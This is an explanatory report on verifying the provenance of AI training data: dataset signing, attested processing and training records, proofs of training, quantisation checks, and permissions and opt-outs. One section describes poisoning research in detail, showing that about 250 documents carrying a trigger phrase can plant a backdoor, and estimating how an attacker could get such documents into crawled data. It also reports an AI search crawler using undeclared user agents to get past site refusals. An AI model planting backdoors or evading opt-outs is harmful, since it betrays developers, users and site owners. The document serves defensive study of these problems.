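Software that makes manifests may not hash the full contents of every file. Filoma, a small open-source tool, does so in its "full" mode, but the default mode for its quick snapshots uses only each file's name, size and modification time. An intruder could change "10 mg" to "90 mg" in a plain text file without changing its size, then reset the modification time, and the default mode would miss the edit.

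When the maintainer revises the dataset, the new signed statement should include the root hash of the previous version so that users can follow the sequence. LAION's maintainers, for example, learned that their list included links to suspected child abuse images. They compared it with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and addresses, removed 2,236 links, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) gives the history. If they had signed the original, that signature would still be valid, so they would need to sign a second statement telling users to stop using the old version.

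### What the 2025 government guidance asks for

NSA and its partner agencies recommend most of this procedure. Organisations should sign the original data, and anyone who later changes it should sign the revision, preferably with trusted certificate authorities verifying the signatures. A permanently altered item, such as a cropped image, should become a new entry in an append-only signed database. The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails. Dataset curators should certify, to the best of their ability, that the data contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. This goes further than the assurance the agencies want from providers, which covers only data known to be compromised.

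Parts of this already exist. Several image datasets have published digests, and img2dataset can check them. Ordinary signing software can sign a manifest, and CoSAI's paper covers datasets as well as models. Certificate Transparency shows that public append-only logs work on a very large scale, and Carlini and colleagues propose similar logs for datasets, which would expose a maintainer who gave different lists to different users. The guidance sets no standard test or wording for certification. It calls filtering out malicious data a "best-effort endeavor" and asks providers to supply evidence that their filters work. A developer who receives a certificate will have to judge that evidence case by case.

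The append-only record also conflicts with the need to delete data, since a maintainer can't keep illegal images just to preserve the history. The NSA accepts that older material may have to be deleted. One solution is to delete the image and keep its digest in the log.

Data taken straight from a web crawl has no original curated version to hash, so the guidance offers less help with it. It suggests relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it favours old information. When a medicines agency lowers a maximum dose, the new figure is at first on one website while the old one is on hundreds. The guidance advises organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it until some trust infrastructure exists.

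### Two hundred and fifty documents

An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that signing most of a dataset does not remove most of the danger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

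Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that would make the model write gibberish only when the trigger was present. The researchers measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the model's output is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

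The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data. The same pattern held when finished models were fine-tuned to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

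The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on model size and how far training has progressed, so the figure of 250 should not be treated as universal. Souly and colleagues say explicitly that they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites them as having shown that it does.

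### A few unsigned documents, or one bad signer

Suppose 250 documents are enough, and a developer has a dataset of *N* documents of which a fraction *u* is unsigned. To keep the number of unsigned documents below 250, the developer needs

$$
u < \frac{250}{N}
$$

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, *N* is 260 million and *u* has to be below about one in a million. If 99.9% of the documents are signed, 260,000 are still unsigned, more than a thousand times as many as the attacker needs. With ten times as much data, the permitted fraction would be ten times smaller.

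The attacker still has to get documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers the harder part. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the difficulty for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these gives

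$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which automated software could manage. In a separate test with poison that favoured one brand over another, later training with clean data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about today's much bigger ones.

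Neither hashes nor signatures would stop these comments if they were already on the page when the curator hashed it or the publisher signed it. If the medicines agency signed a whole page with a comment section, its signature would cover a stranger's text as well as its own, so it should sign the guideline separately.

Now suppose every document is signed, by 1,000 publishers with 260,000 documents each. If each publisher has an independent 0.1% chance per year of losing its key or employing a dishonest insider, the probability that this happens to at least one of them within a year is

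$$
1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63
$$

The thief or insider has to change fewer than 0.1% of that publisher's documents, and every signature will still be valid. The developer could limit how much text it accepts from each signer. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, so a limit of 100,000 tokens would force the attacker to use at least five signers. But that limit would also discard more than 99.9% of each honest publisher's text, and an attacker can register five names cheaply. The signatures are more useful after somebody discovers the theft, because the developer then has to search 260,000 documents instead of 260 million.

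## Attested records of processing and training

A maintainer's signature on a dataset covers the files as published, but an AI company rarely trains on exactly those files. It filters out low-quality pages, removes duplicates and adds data from elsewhere. Each change produces files that the maintainer never signed. To connect a finished model to the original dataset, the company needs a signed record of every step in between.

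### One record for each step

Suppose a company trains an assistant for hospital pharmacists on a signed collection of medical web pages, which includes the medicines agency's dosage guideline. After each step, the system that did the work signs an attestation with these contents:

| Step | Inputs | Process | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | *h*<sub>0</sub>, the published collection | Filter program, version and settings | *h*<sub>1</sub> | Data service |
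| Deduplication | *h*<sub>1</sub> | Deduplication program, version and settings | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Data service |
| Training | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Training code, settings and random seed | *h*<sub>3</sub>, the raw model | Training service |
| Fine-tuning | *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>, a set of pharmacists' questions with answers | Fine-tuning code and settings | *h*<sub>5</sub>, the finished model | Training service |

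Software engineers already keep attested records of how programs are built. The open-source framework in-toto provides a common format, in which a statement lists the name and digest (a cryptographic hash) of each output, followed by a claim about the outputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a claim for software builds that identifies the inputs, the settings and the service that ran the build. SLSA also grades the records. At the lowest level, a record only has to exist. At the highest, the build service signs it with a key that the people using the service can't access, so they can't write a false record by hand and sign it.

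The hospital checks the chain backwards:

1. It hashes the model it received, gets *h*<sub>5</sub>, and finds the record with that output.
2. It checks the record's signature and decides whether it trusts that signer for that step.
3. It takes the input digests from the record and looks for earlier records with those outputs.
4. It repeats this until it reaches *h*<sub>0</sub>, which it compares with the digest the maintainer signed.

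The hospital can do all this without seeing the training data. But nobody made a record for *h*<sub>4</sub>, so the hospital has to trust the company about where the pharmacists' questions came from.

CoSAI calls a signed digest an integrity claim, a signed record of process and inputs a provenance claim, and anything else a general property claim. Matching digests link provenance claims into a chain, but properties don't automatically carry over from one step to the next. An attestation that *h*<sub>2</sub> contains no patient names does not apply to the finished model, because the fine-tuning set may contain some.

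### When one record is missing

Suppose the company loses the deduplication record. The filtering record ends with *h*<sub>1</sub> and the training record starts with *h*<sub>2</sub>. Every remaining signature is valid, but the hospital can't tell how one became the other. The company may only have removed duplicates, or someone may have added 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The hospital can then infer very little about the model from the maintainer's signature. If the company kept the data and the program, it can run the deduplication again and check whether the output's digest is *h*<sub>2</sub>. A hospital that checks only signatures, without comparing digests, wouldn't notice the gap.

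CoSAI points out that an insider could also alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing it at both points.

A bill of materials is a simpler document that lists a product's components. Two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can list a model's datasets and the other models it builds on. This helps a company find every model that used a bad dataset. But a list of components alone doesn't show that the company used them, and someone could change an unsigned list without readers noticing.

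In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) find that claims about training are rarely bound cryptographically to the models and datasets they describe. They propose an automatic gate that checks the evidence before a company trains on a dataset, or fine-tunes or deploys a model. So far they have only a design and a plan for testing it.

### Sigstore and the model-signing format

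A company that signs records with the same private key for years has to protect it all that time. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by using a new key for each record. The signer logs in with an existing account and generates a key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that binds the public key to the account and lasts about ten minutes. The signer signs the record, enters the signature and certificate in a public log, and discards the private key. A verifier later checks that the logged time falls within those ten minutes. The same combination of short lifetimes and trusted timestamps limited the damage from the agency's stolen key.

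An attacker who takes over the account can still sign, so its owner has to watch the log for unfamiliar entries. Cloudflare failed to do this for its certificates.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing models of any file type. The publisher writes a manifest of the model's files as an in-toto statement, then stores it with the signature and certificate in a separate file. The format accepts both Sigstore and conventional certificates, and the publisher can add further claims, such as the model's intended use.

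According to a September 2025 CoSAI paper co-edited by an NVIDIA employee, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, making NGC the first major model library to do so at scale. The signatures attest only to integrity, so a hospital can check that a model is the one NVIDIA released but can't use the signature to trace it back to its training data. CoSAI describes support for signed provenance as a goal for later releases of the signing software.

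### Did the recorded training run take place?

A company could train on one dataset and sign a record that names another. Every digest in the record would still match its file, because the company chose which files to list.

Researchers have tried three ways to link a record to the computation it describes. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) uses secure hardware that signs a statement about the program it runs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) proves the computation mathematically, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the computational overhead of later systems of this kind. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), an auditor repeats parts of the training.

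| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | A known program read this data and produced this model | Correct training on this data produced this model | The saved stages of training are consistent with this data |
| Who can check | Anyone with the chip makers' reference values | Anyone | An auditor who sees the data and the model |
| Largest model shown | 124 million parameters trained in full, 8 billion fine-tuned | 10 million trained in full, 13 billion fine-tuned | 124 million trained for the test, 1 billion from published checkpoints |
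| Measured overhead | Up to 6% for training, 1% to 2% for fine-tuning | 15 minutes per training step; for fine-tuning, about 1,000 times the step itself | 1.3% of the training cost, plus any repeated training |
| What the verifier still trusts | The chip makers and whoever can touch the machine | The cryptography and the software that implements it | The auditor, and that nobody made changes too small to detect |

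The fine-tuning figures for the first two methods come from LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

### Secure hardware

A secure processor isolates a program and its memory even from the computer's operator. It hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer. The same protection now extends to the GPUs that do most of the computation in training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a relying party checks one signed report from the Intel processor and another from the NVIDIA GPU.

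In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, the training program hashes the data as it reads it, then hashes the finished model. The processor then signs a statement containing both hashes and the hash of the program. If the company replaced the program with one that misreported its data, the program's hash would change and the verifier would reject the statement.

Large datasets make this harder, because they stay on an ordinary disk, where someone could alter them during training, and the program reads them in random order. The researchers therefore used a hash that doesn't depend on the order. In simplified form, it is

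$$
M = \prod_i H(x_i) \bmod p
$$

where *H* turns each record *x*<sub>i</sub> into a number and *p* is a 2048-bit prime. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, the same records always give the same *M*. This took about 2.4 milliseconds per record, whatever the program then did with it. It lengthened the training of GPT-2, an older language model, from 401 to 425 minutes, but it made a much lighter preprocessing job take 60% longer. Loading the whole dataset into protected memory first reduced the cost to almost nothing, though this only works if the dataset fits.

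These figures compare runs on the same secure machine with and without the record-keeping, so they leave out the overhead of the secure mode. The tests also used a single GPU, whereas large models are trained on clusters. For companies with older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a small trusted program on a secure processor that repeats random samples of the GPUs' work.

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current secure processors and, in some cases, forge attestations. This is a serious weakness for training records, because the company whose honesty is in question may own the servers. The method would be more convincing if an independent data centre housed the servers.

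### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private data. The company first publishes commitments to its dataset and model. A commitment fixes the contents as a digest does, but also lets the company prove facts about the contents without disclosing them. It then writes each training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all, with a negligible chance that a false claim would pass verification.

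Checking such a proof is easy. For Abbaszadeh and colleagues' image classifier, the proof took 1.63 megabytes and 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps or the size of the dataset. Producing it was the problem. Each step used 16 images and took 15 minutes to prove, so a run of 10,000 steps would need

$$
10{,}000 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 150{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 104 \text{ days}
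$$

to get through 160,000 images. Xia and colleagues explain that proof systems calculate with large whole numbers, which AI chips handle poorly, and have to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters requires 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the software processes the layers one at a time.

VeriLoRA, one of the reviewed systems, takes two to four minutes per step to prove fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That could be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run. But the proof starts from a commitment to an existing model and doesn't show what data that model was trained on, so even a valid proof would not reveal that someone had poisoned the original training.

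Proofs also need ordinary provenance records to be useful. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses provenance records to establish which datasets the company was allowed to use, and the proof to show which batches it used.

Some "proofs of training" prove something other than how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the company has committed to the model, which stops the company from preparing for the test. The paper reports proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion parameters in 131 seconds, which seems to be a huge improvement, but the proof does not involve the training data. In CoSAI's terms it is a general property claim, and it can't connect the assistant to *h*<sub>2</sub>.

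### Re-execution from checkpoints

Developers routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In Choi and colleagues' method, the developer gives an auditor its data, code and checkpoints. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the auditor accepts any result within a set distance of that checkpoint.

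Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so the researchers developed a cheaper test. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measure

$$
\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unused examples} - \text{loss on } d
$$

where loss is the size of the model's prediction error. This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. If it doesn't, the company may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data. The test worked with only 1% of the examples.

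The company might also try to construct a false dataset that leads to the same model. To prevent this, it has to calculate its random seed from the hashes of all its training examples. The seed determines the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Changing one word in the dosage guideline would therefore reorder the entire dataset, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

The method is much weaker against small additions. The researchers' GPT-2 run had 18 segments between checkpoints. If an attacker adds documents to one segment and the auditor repeats two segments at random, the chance of including the altered one is 2/18, or 11%. A large addition makes the model change unusually fast, so the auditor can see where to look, but a modest one may not. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect backdoors or copyright violations, so it probably wouldn't find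 250 poisoned documents. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the training data depends on how the model behaves and isn't known in advance.

A regulator might still use re-execution to check whether a company concealed a large part of its dataset, if the company is willing to show its data and model to the auditor. For a public claim about a full training run, secure hardware is the only one of the three with tolerable overhead. No method helps if the poisoned documents were already in *h*<sub>2</sub>, because the company would then truthfully prove that it trained on them.

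### Signed conversions of signed models

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantised version, often made by a third party, which stores each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. The original developer has signed the full model and the third party can sign the quantised one, but neither signature shows that the second file came from the first. A dishonest third party could add a backdoor and sign the result with a valid key.

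The hospital could repeat the conversion and compare digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this is possible for the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Two contained no GGUF model. None of the other 198 recorded the software environment used for the conversion, such as the compiler and its settings. The original model and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them.

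The environment matters because two honest people can quantise a model from the same inputs and produce different files. Quantisation stores each parameter as a small code, multiplied by a scale that a block of parameters shares, and the software searches for the best scale. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once, while others round twice. When two candidate scales are nearly tied, this difference in rounding can change which one the software chooses. Turning off the combined operation made the results identical on the two kinds of computer tested, with no measurable loss of quality in a test on one model.

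These files may still be reproducible despite the result of 0 out of 198. The format has no field where a publisher could record the environment. Liu and Tsai looked more closely at four repositories and could not recreate any of the 4-bit files from the published descriptions alone. Once they supplied the missing compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on a standard PC processor. All four repositories came from one publisher, so the success rate elsewhere may differ.

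The converter also needs to publish the calibration file, a set of statistics on which parameters matter most. When the researchers recalculated one from the same text, the numbers differed slightly and 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data changed. Liu and Tsai recommend that converters sign a manifest covering the original model, the calibration file, the settings and the environment. Even a signed manifest wouldn't catch an original model designed to misbehave only after quantisation, because an honest converter would reproduce the bad behaviour exactly.

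### A proposed record for the whole life of a model

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single chain of signed records linking the training data to each answer. The chain has a record for the dataset, the model, any quantised version, its installation on a server and every output. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. If a hospital's AI assistant gave a pharmacist the wrong dose, the hospital could show which model produced the answer and follow the records back to the dataset that model was supposed to have learned from.

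The document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, so it is one author's proposal and not an IETF standard. Sharif, who works for a security company, published this first version on 31 March 2026, and it was due to expire on 2 October unless he renewed it.

The proposal leaves several of the gaps open. It has no separate records for filtering, deduplication or fine-tuning. The model's record refers to the dataset's record, but nothing shows that the company trained on that dataset. An example dataset record includes claims that all the data is licensed and that screening found no poisoned documents, but the reader has to trust the signer on both. For quantised models, the draft's check compares the size of each layer's errors with a limit. Liu and Tsai found that a carefully targeted change can evade statistical checks of this kind. The draft includes a field for secure-hardware attestation,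 but only in the record of the model's installation on a server. A similar field in the model's own record could help tie the model to its training run.

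## Whether data may be used

Suppose an editor at a pharmacy journal finds one of the journal's articles in a company's training set and wants to know who gave permission. The company may have a signed and accurate record of every processing step, but the record shows only that the company used the article.

### What a permission has to contain

Software can decide whether a company may use an item only if the permission includes:

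1. the data it covers, preferably identified by digest
2. the uses it allows, such as training, retrieval or search
3. the person granting it, with evidence that they are entitled to
4. the dates between which it holds
5. a place to look for a withdrawal

Let *p* be the statement "the company may train on this article" and *G* the person granting permission. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, the company needs to know that *G* says *p* and that *G* controls *p*, meaning that *G* has the authority to grant this permission. A signature can establish that *G* says *p*, and software can compare digests and dates and look up withdrawals. Whether *G* controls *p* depends on authorship, contracts, and sometimes the consent of people the data describes, so nobody can determine this from the file.

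An ordinary licence label covers this list poorly. For example, a dataset page may be marked "CC BY 4.0", a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit. It is often unclear whether the label applies to the data, the accompanying code, or both. The licence allows copying and adaptation in general but has no separate term for AI training. It lasts as long as the copyright, and the licensor cannot revoke it for people who follow its terms. Usually the only evidence of who granted it is the name of the account that uploaded the files.

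### Labels on dataset hosts

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked the licence labels for 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. Annotators looked for a licence the creators had given the data itself, then compared it with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. Between 69% and 72% of the datasets had no licence label, depending on the site. The annotators reduced this to 31% by searching the creators' papers and pages.

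Licence labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures include restricted datasets with no label, which a careful developer would avoid anyway. A label that wrongly allows commercial use is more dangerous. Of the 432 datasets in the audit that their creators had limited to non-commercial or academic use, 122 (28%) were labelled for commercial use on Hugging Face. The researchers think contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

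Some of the datasets counted as restricted fall under OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models. It is disputed whether those terms bind people who did not generate the output themselves. The audit dates from 2023, and the labels may have improved since.

Even the corrected labels record only what creators reported about their own datasets. Mahari and colleagues note that most developers assume they alone own a dataset, although much of the text came from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A corrected label is therefore better evidence that *G* says *p*, but it is no evidence that *G* controls *p*.

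### Refusals on the open web

Most web pages have no licence label, so developers check whether the website has refused permission. They usually look in robots.txt, a file at a fixed address on the site that names crawlers and lists the paths they should not fetch.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced these refusals across 14,000 web domains whose text is in three public training corpora. The sample combined about 4,000 domains that contributed the most text with 10,000 others chosen at random. The researchers collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from a web archive, covering January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely blocked at least one of the AI developers or archives they tracked.

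By this measure, the restricted share of all text rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Sites did not restrict any single developer that much. In the largest domains of one corpus, they restricted OpenAI's crawlers for 25.9% of the text, Google's AI crawler for 9.8% and Meta's for 4.1%. Terms of service restricted 45% to 55% of the text in the three corpora and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

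Later studies count websites instead of text, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 9.5% of the popular sites they examined disallowed the crawler of Common Crawl, the public archive behind many training sets, while 4.0% disallowed Google's search crawler. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% of the German sites to 3.82% of the Czech ones. Popular sites opted out far more often, including 31.3% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular.

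Lawenda also matched the files against website platforms' templates to find out who had written the refusals. On the Czech list, one template from the shop platform Shoptet produced 78% of them. Without that template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet added the refusal to its shops in one release in August or September 2026. Settings on by default reached 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites, while settings that owners have to switch on reached at most 2.1%.

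So a refusal may come from a company whose customers never noticed the setting. Those customers also may not own the rights to everything on their sites. A Hamburg appeal court accepted an image agency's opt-out as the photographer's because the agency held a licence from the photographer. Whether a platform's default counts in the same way is still legally unsettled.

Developers who rely on Common Crawl's list of sites will underestimate how many sites opt out, because a site that blocks its crawler rarely gets onto the list. Lawenda found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs in a random sample of registered Slovak domains. Checking only robots.txt also misses opt-outs stated elsewhere. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) searched part of the DataComp image collection for restrictions in image metadata, copyright notices, watermarks and robots.txt, and found very little overlap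 between the items each method identified.

Honouring refusals can lower the quality of the remaining data. According to Lawenda, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that honours every refusal may therefore need to weight or filter its news sources more carefully.

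### Ways to state a permission

Robots.txt controls which crawlers may fetch a page, but many crawlers fetch for several purposes. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests came from these mixed-use bots, so a site that blocks them to prevent training may also disappear from search.

Two IETF drafts from August 2026 propose a remedy. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two uses, search and training a generative model, that a site can allow or disallow. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes how to send these preferences with each page or put them in robots.txt. The medicines agency could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to allow its guideline to be used for search but not for training generative models.

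The draft vocabulary has no term for a hospital assistant retrieving and summarising the guideline. The assistant does not train a model, and the definition of search excludes generated summaries. Its use of the page would therefore count as "unknown", and the draft leaves the recipient to decide what to do. The working group has not yet reached consensus on the definitions, so this may change.

The drafts also limit withdrawal. If the agency switches from `y` to `n`, the change applies only after a crawler has fetched the new robots.txt and refetched the page. A developer can go further. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, describes how its developers applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013 before training the model.

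Really Simple Licensing (RSL), whose first full version appeared in December 2025, lets a site set terms and prices for the use of its content. A line in robots.txt points to a licence file, which can allow training for free, in return for credit, or for a fee charged per crawl or each time the content is used in an answer. A crawler that accepts the terms can obtain a token from a licensing server and present it when it fetches the page. The token can show that the crawler's operator agreed to the terms, but not that the site had the right to offer them.

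Signed media can include an opt-out too. Early versions of the C2PA specification had an assertion that marked training, other AI uses and data mining as allowed, not allowed or constrained. C2PA dropped it in version 2.0, and the separate Creator Assertions Working Group now maintains it. The group also has an assertion that lets a named person or organisation sign, which matters because a camera's certificate is not evidence of who owns the copyright.

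The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote a common set of metadata fields for data that companies exchange privately. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit lists eight areas, including source, lineage, legal rights, intended use and restrictions. The standards body OASIS took over the work in 2025. According to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026), a draft was open for public review until 12 June 2026. The fields match the requirements for a permission better than a licence label does, but a supplier can fill them in wrongly. A buyer who wants evidence of who made the entries needs a signature over both the metadata and the data's digest.

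| Method | Signed? | Survives copying? | Who has to honour it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | No | No, it stays on the website | Nobody under the protocol itself, but it can count as an opt-out under EU law |
| IETF preferences | No | Only if the crawler stores them with the page | Recipients choose, subject to the same law |
| Really Simple Licensing | The basic licence file is not | Only where someone has embedded the terms in the file | Whoever accepts the licence, and others subject to the same law |
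| Opt-out in signed media | Yes | Until someone strips the manifest | Nobody under the standard, subject to the same law |
| OASIS metadata | Not by itself | If each holder passes it on | Parties to a contract that requires it |

None of these stays with a paragraph when someone copies it into a new page. Illyes and Thomson point out that plain text has no standard place for metadata.

The EU law in the table allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has appropriately reserved that use, for example in machine-readable form. Providers of general-purpose AI models must identify and respect these reservations. Signatories of a voluntary EU code of practice have promised to follow robots.txt, according to Project DisCo, a technology-industry advocacy site.

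It is less clear which other formats count. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* describes plans for an agreed list, but the European Commission had not published one by October 2026. Wording can also matter. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. Lawenda found that between 20% and 42% of the sites that refuse crawlers by name list only one operator's crawlers, so their owners may have reserved fewer rights than they think.

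### Crawlers that sign their requests

A site that makes rules for particular crawlers has to recognise them. Crawlers normally identify themselves in a line of text called the user agent, which anyone can copy or leave out. *terms.txt* reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented Perplexity, an AI search company, using undeclared user agents to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler.

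Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the IETF, replaces the line of text with a signature:

1. The crawler's operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the crawler signs the name of the site it is visiting and a short validity period, then adds the signature and the address of its key.
3. The site fetches the key over a connection protected by an ordinary web certificate, then checks the signature and the dates.

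The site's operator can now tell which domain's key signed the request, and another crawler cannot impersonate that domain. Crawlers that don't sign their requests remain unidentified, so the operator has to decide whether to turn away all unsigned visitors, including small archives and researchers who have not adopted the method. The law might not require crawlers to identify themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a dispute over a shopping agent whose developer chose not to announce it as an AI agent. In August 2026 a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won in the dispute.

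Recognising a crawler does not let a website control how its pages are used afterwards. The crawler's signed request for the medicines agency's guideline contains no promise about how the guideline will be used. The crawler's operator can index the page for search this week and train on the stored copy next year, or give the copy to another company, without contacting the agency's server again. If the agency requires a signed promise before it sends the page, it gains evidence for a contract claim but still has to discover the breach. Attested training records could help with that, if the operator made them and let someone inspect them.

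### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, providers report the kinds and approximate amount of data, the names of large public datasets, whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and how they respected opt-outs. For pages they crawled themselves, they list the crawlers' names, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

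C4, one of the corpora that Longpre and colleagues studied, covers 15.9 million domains. A provider that crawled as widely would list about 1.6 million and omit the other 14.3 million. If the medicines agency's domain appeared on the list, the agency would learn that the provider had used something from its site, but not which pages, which edition of the guideline, or whether the provider later filtered the guideline out. The pharmacy journal could not use the list to find the copy of its article on another site.

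Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size, collection period and any cleaning, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the datasets, but it can answer all of these points accurately without identifying individual pages.

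Neither law requires a digest for each item or a signature that binds the summary to a particular model. Full lists could expose trade secrets or reveal where to find illegal or private material. A developer could instead publish the root hash of a Merkle tree and prove to a rights holder that a particular document was in the set. But an exact hash would miss an edited copy, and the rights holder would have to rely on the developer to answer honestly about documents it had left out of the tree.

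### The reposted article

Suppose the pharmacy journal publishes an article about safe doses and prohibits its use for AI training. A blogger copies the text, removes the author's name, signs the page with a key certified for the blog's domain, and attaches a CC BY licence. The page passes a developer's filter because the certificate is valid, the signature matches the text, the licence allows the use, and nobody has announced a withdrawal. The developer still has no permission from the journal.

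The filter has established that the blogger says *p*, but only the journal controls *p*. The CC BY licence does not fix this, because it covers only rights the licensor has authority to license. The developer therefore does not have the licence it thinks it has, though it might have another legal basis for training on the article, such as a copyright exception. Mahari and colleagues found a similar problem, which they call license laundering, in datasets that people repackage under more permissive terms.

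An earlier trusted timestamp from the journal would be useful evidence that its copy existed first. It would not prove ownership, because the journal may have reprinted the article from a news agency, or the author may have kept the right to post it elsewhere. If the journal, like most publishers, never timestamped its copy, the blogger's copy may be the only one with a provable date.

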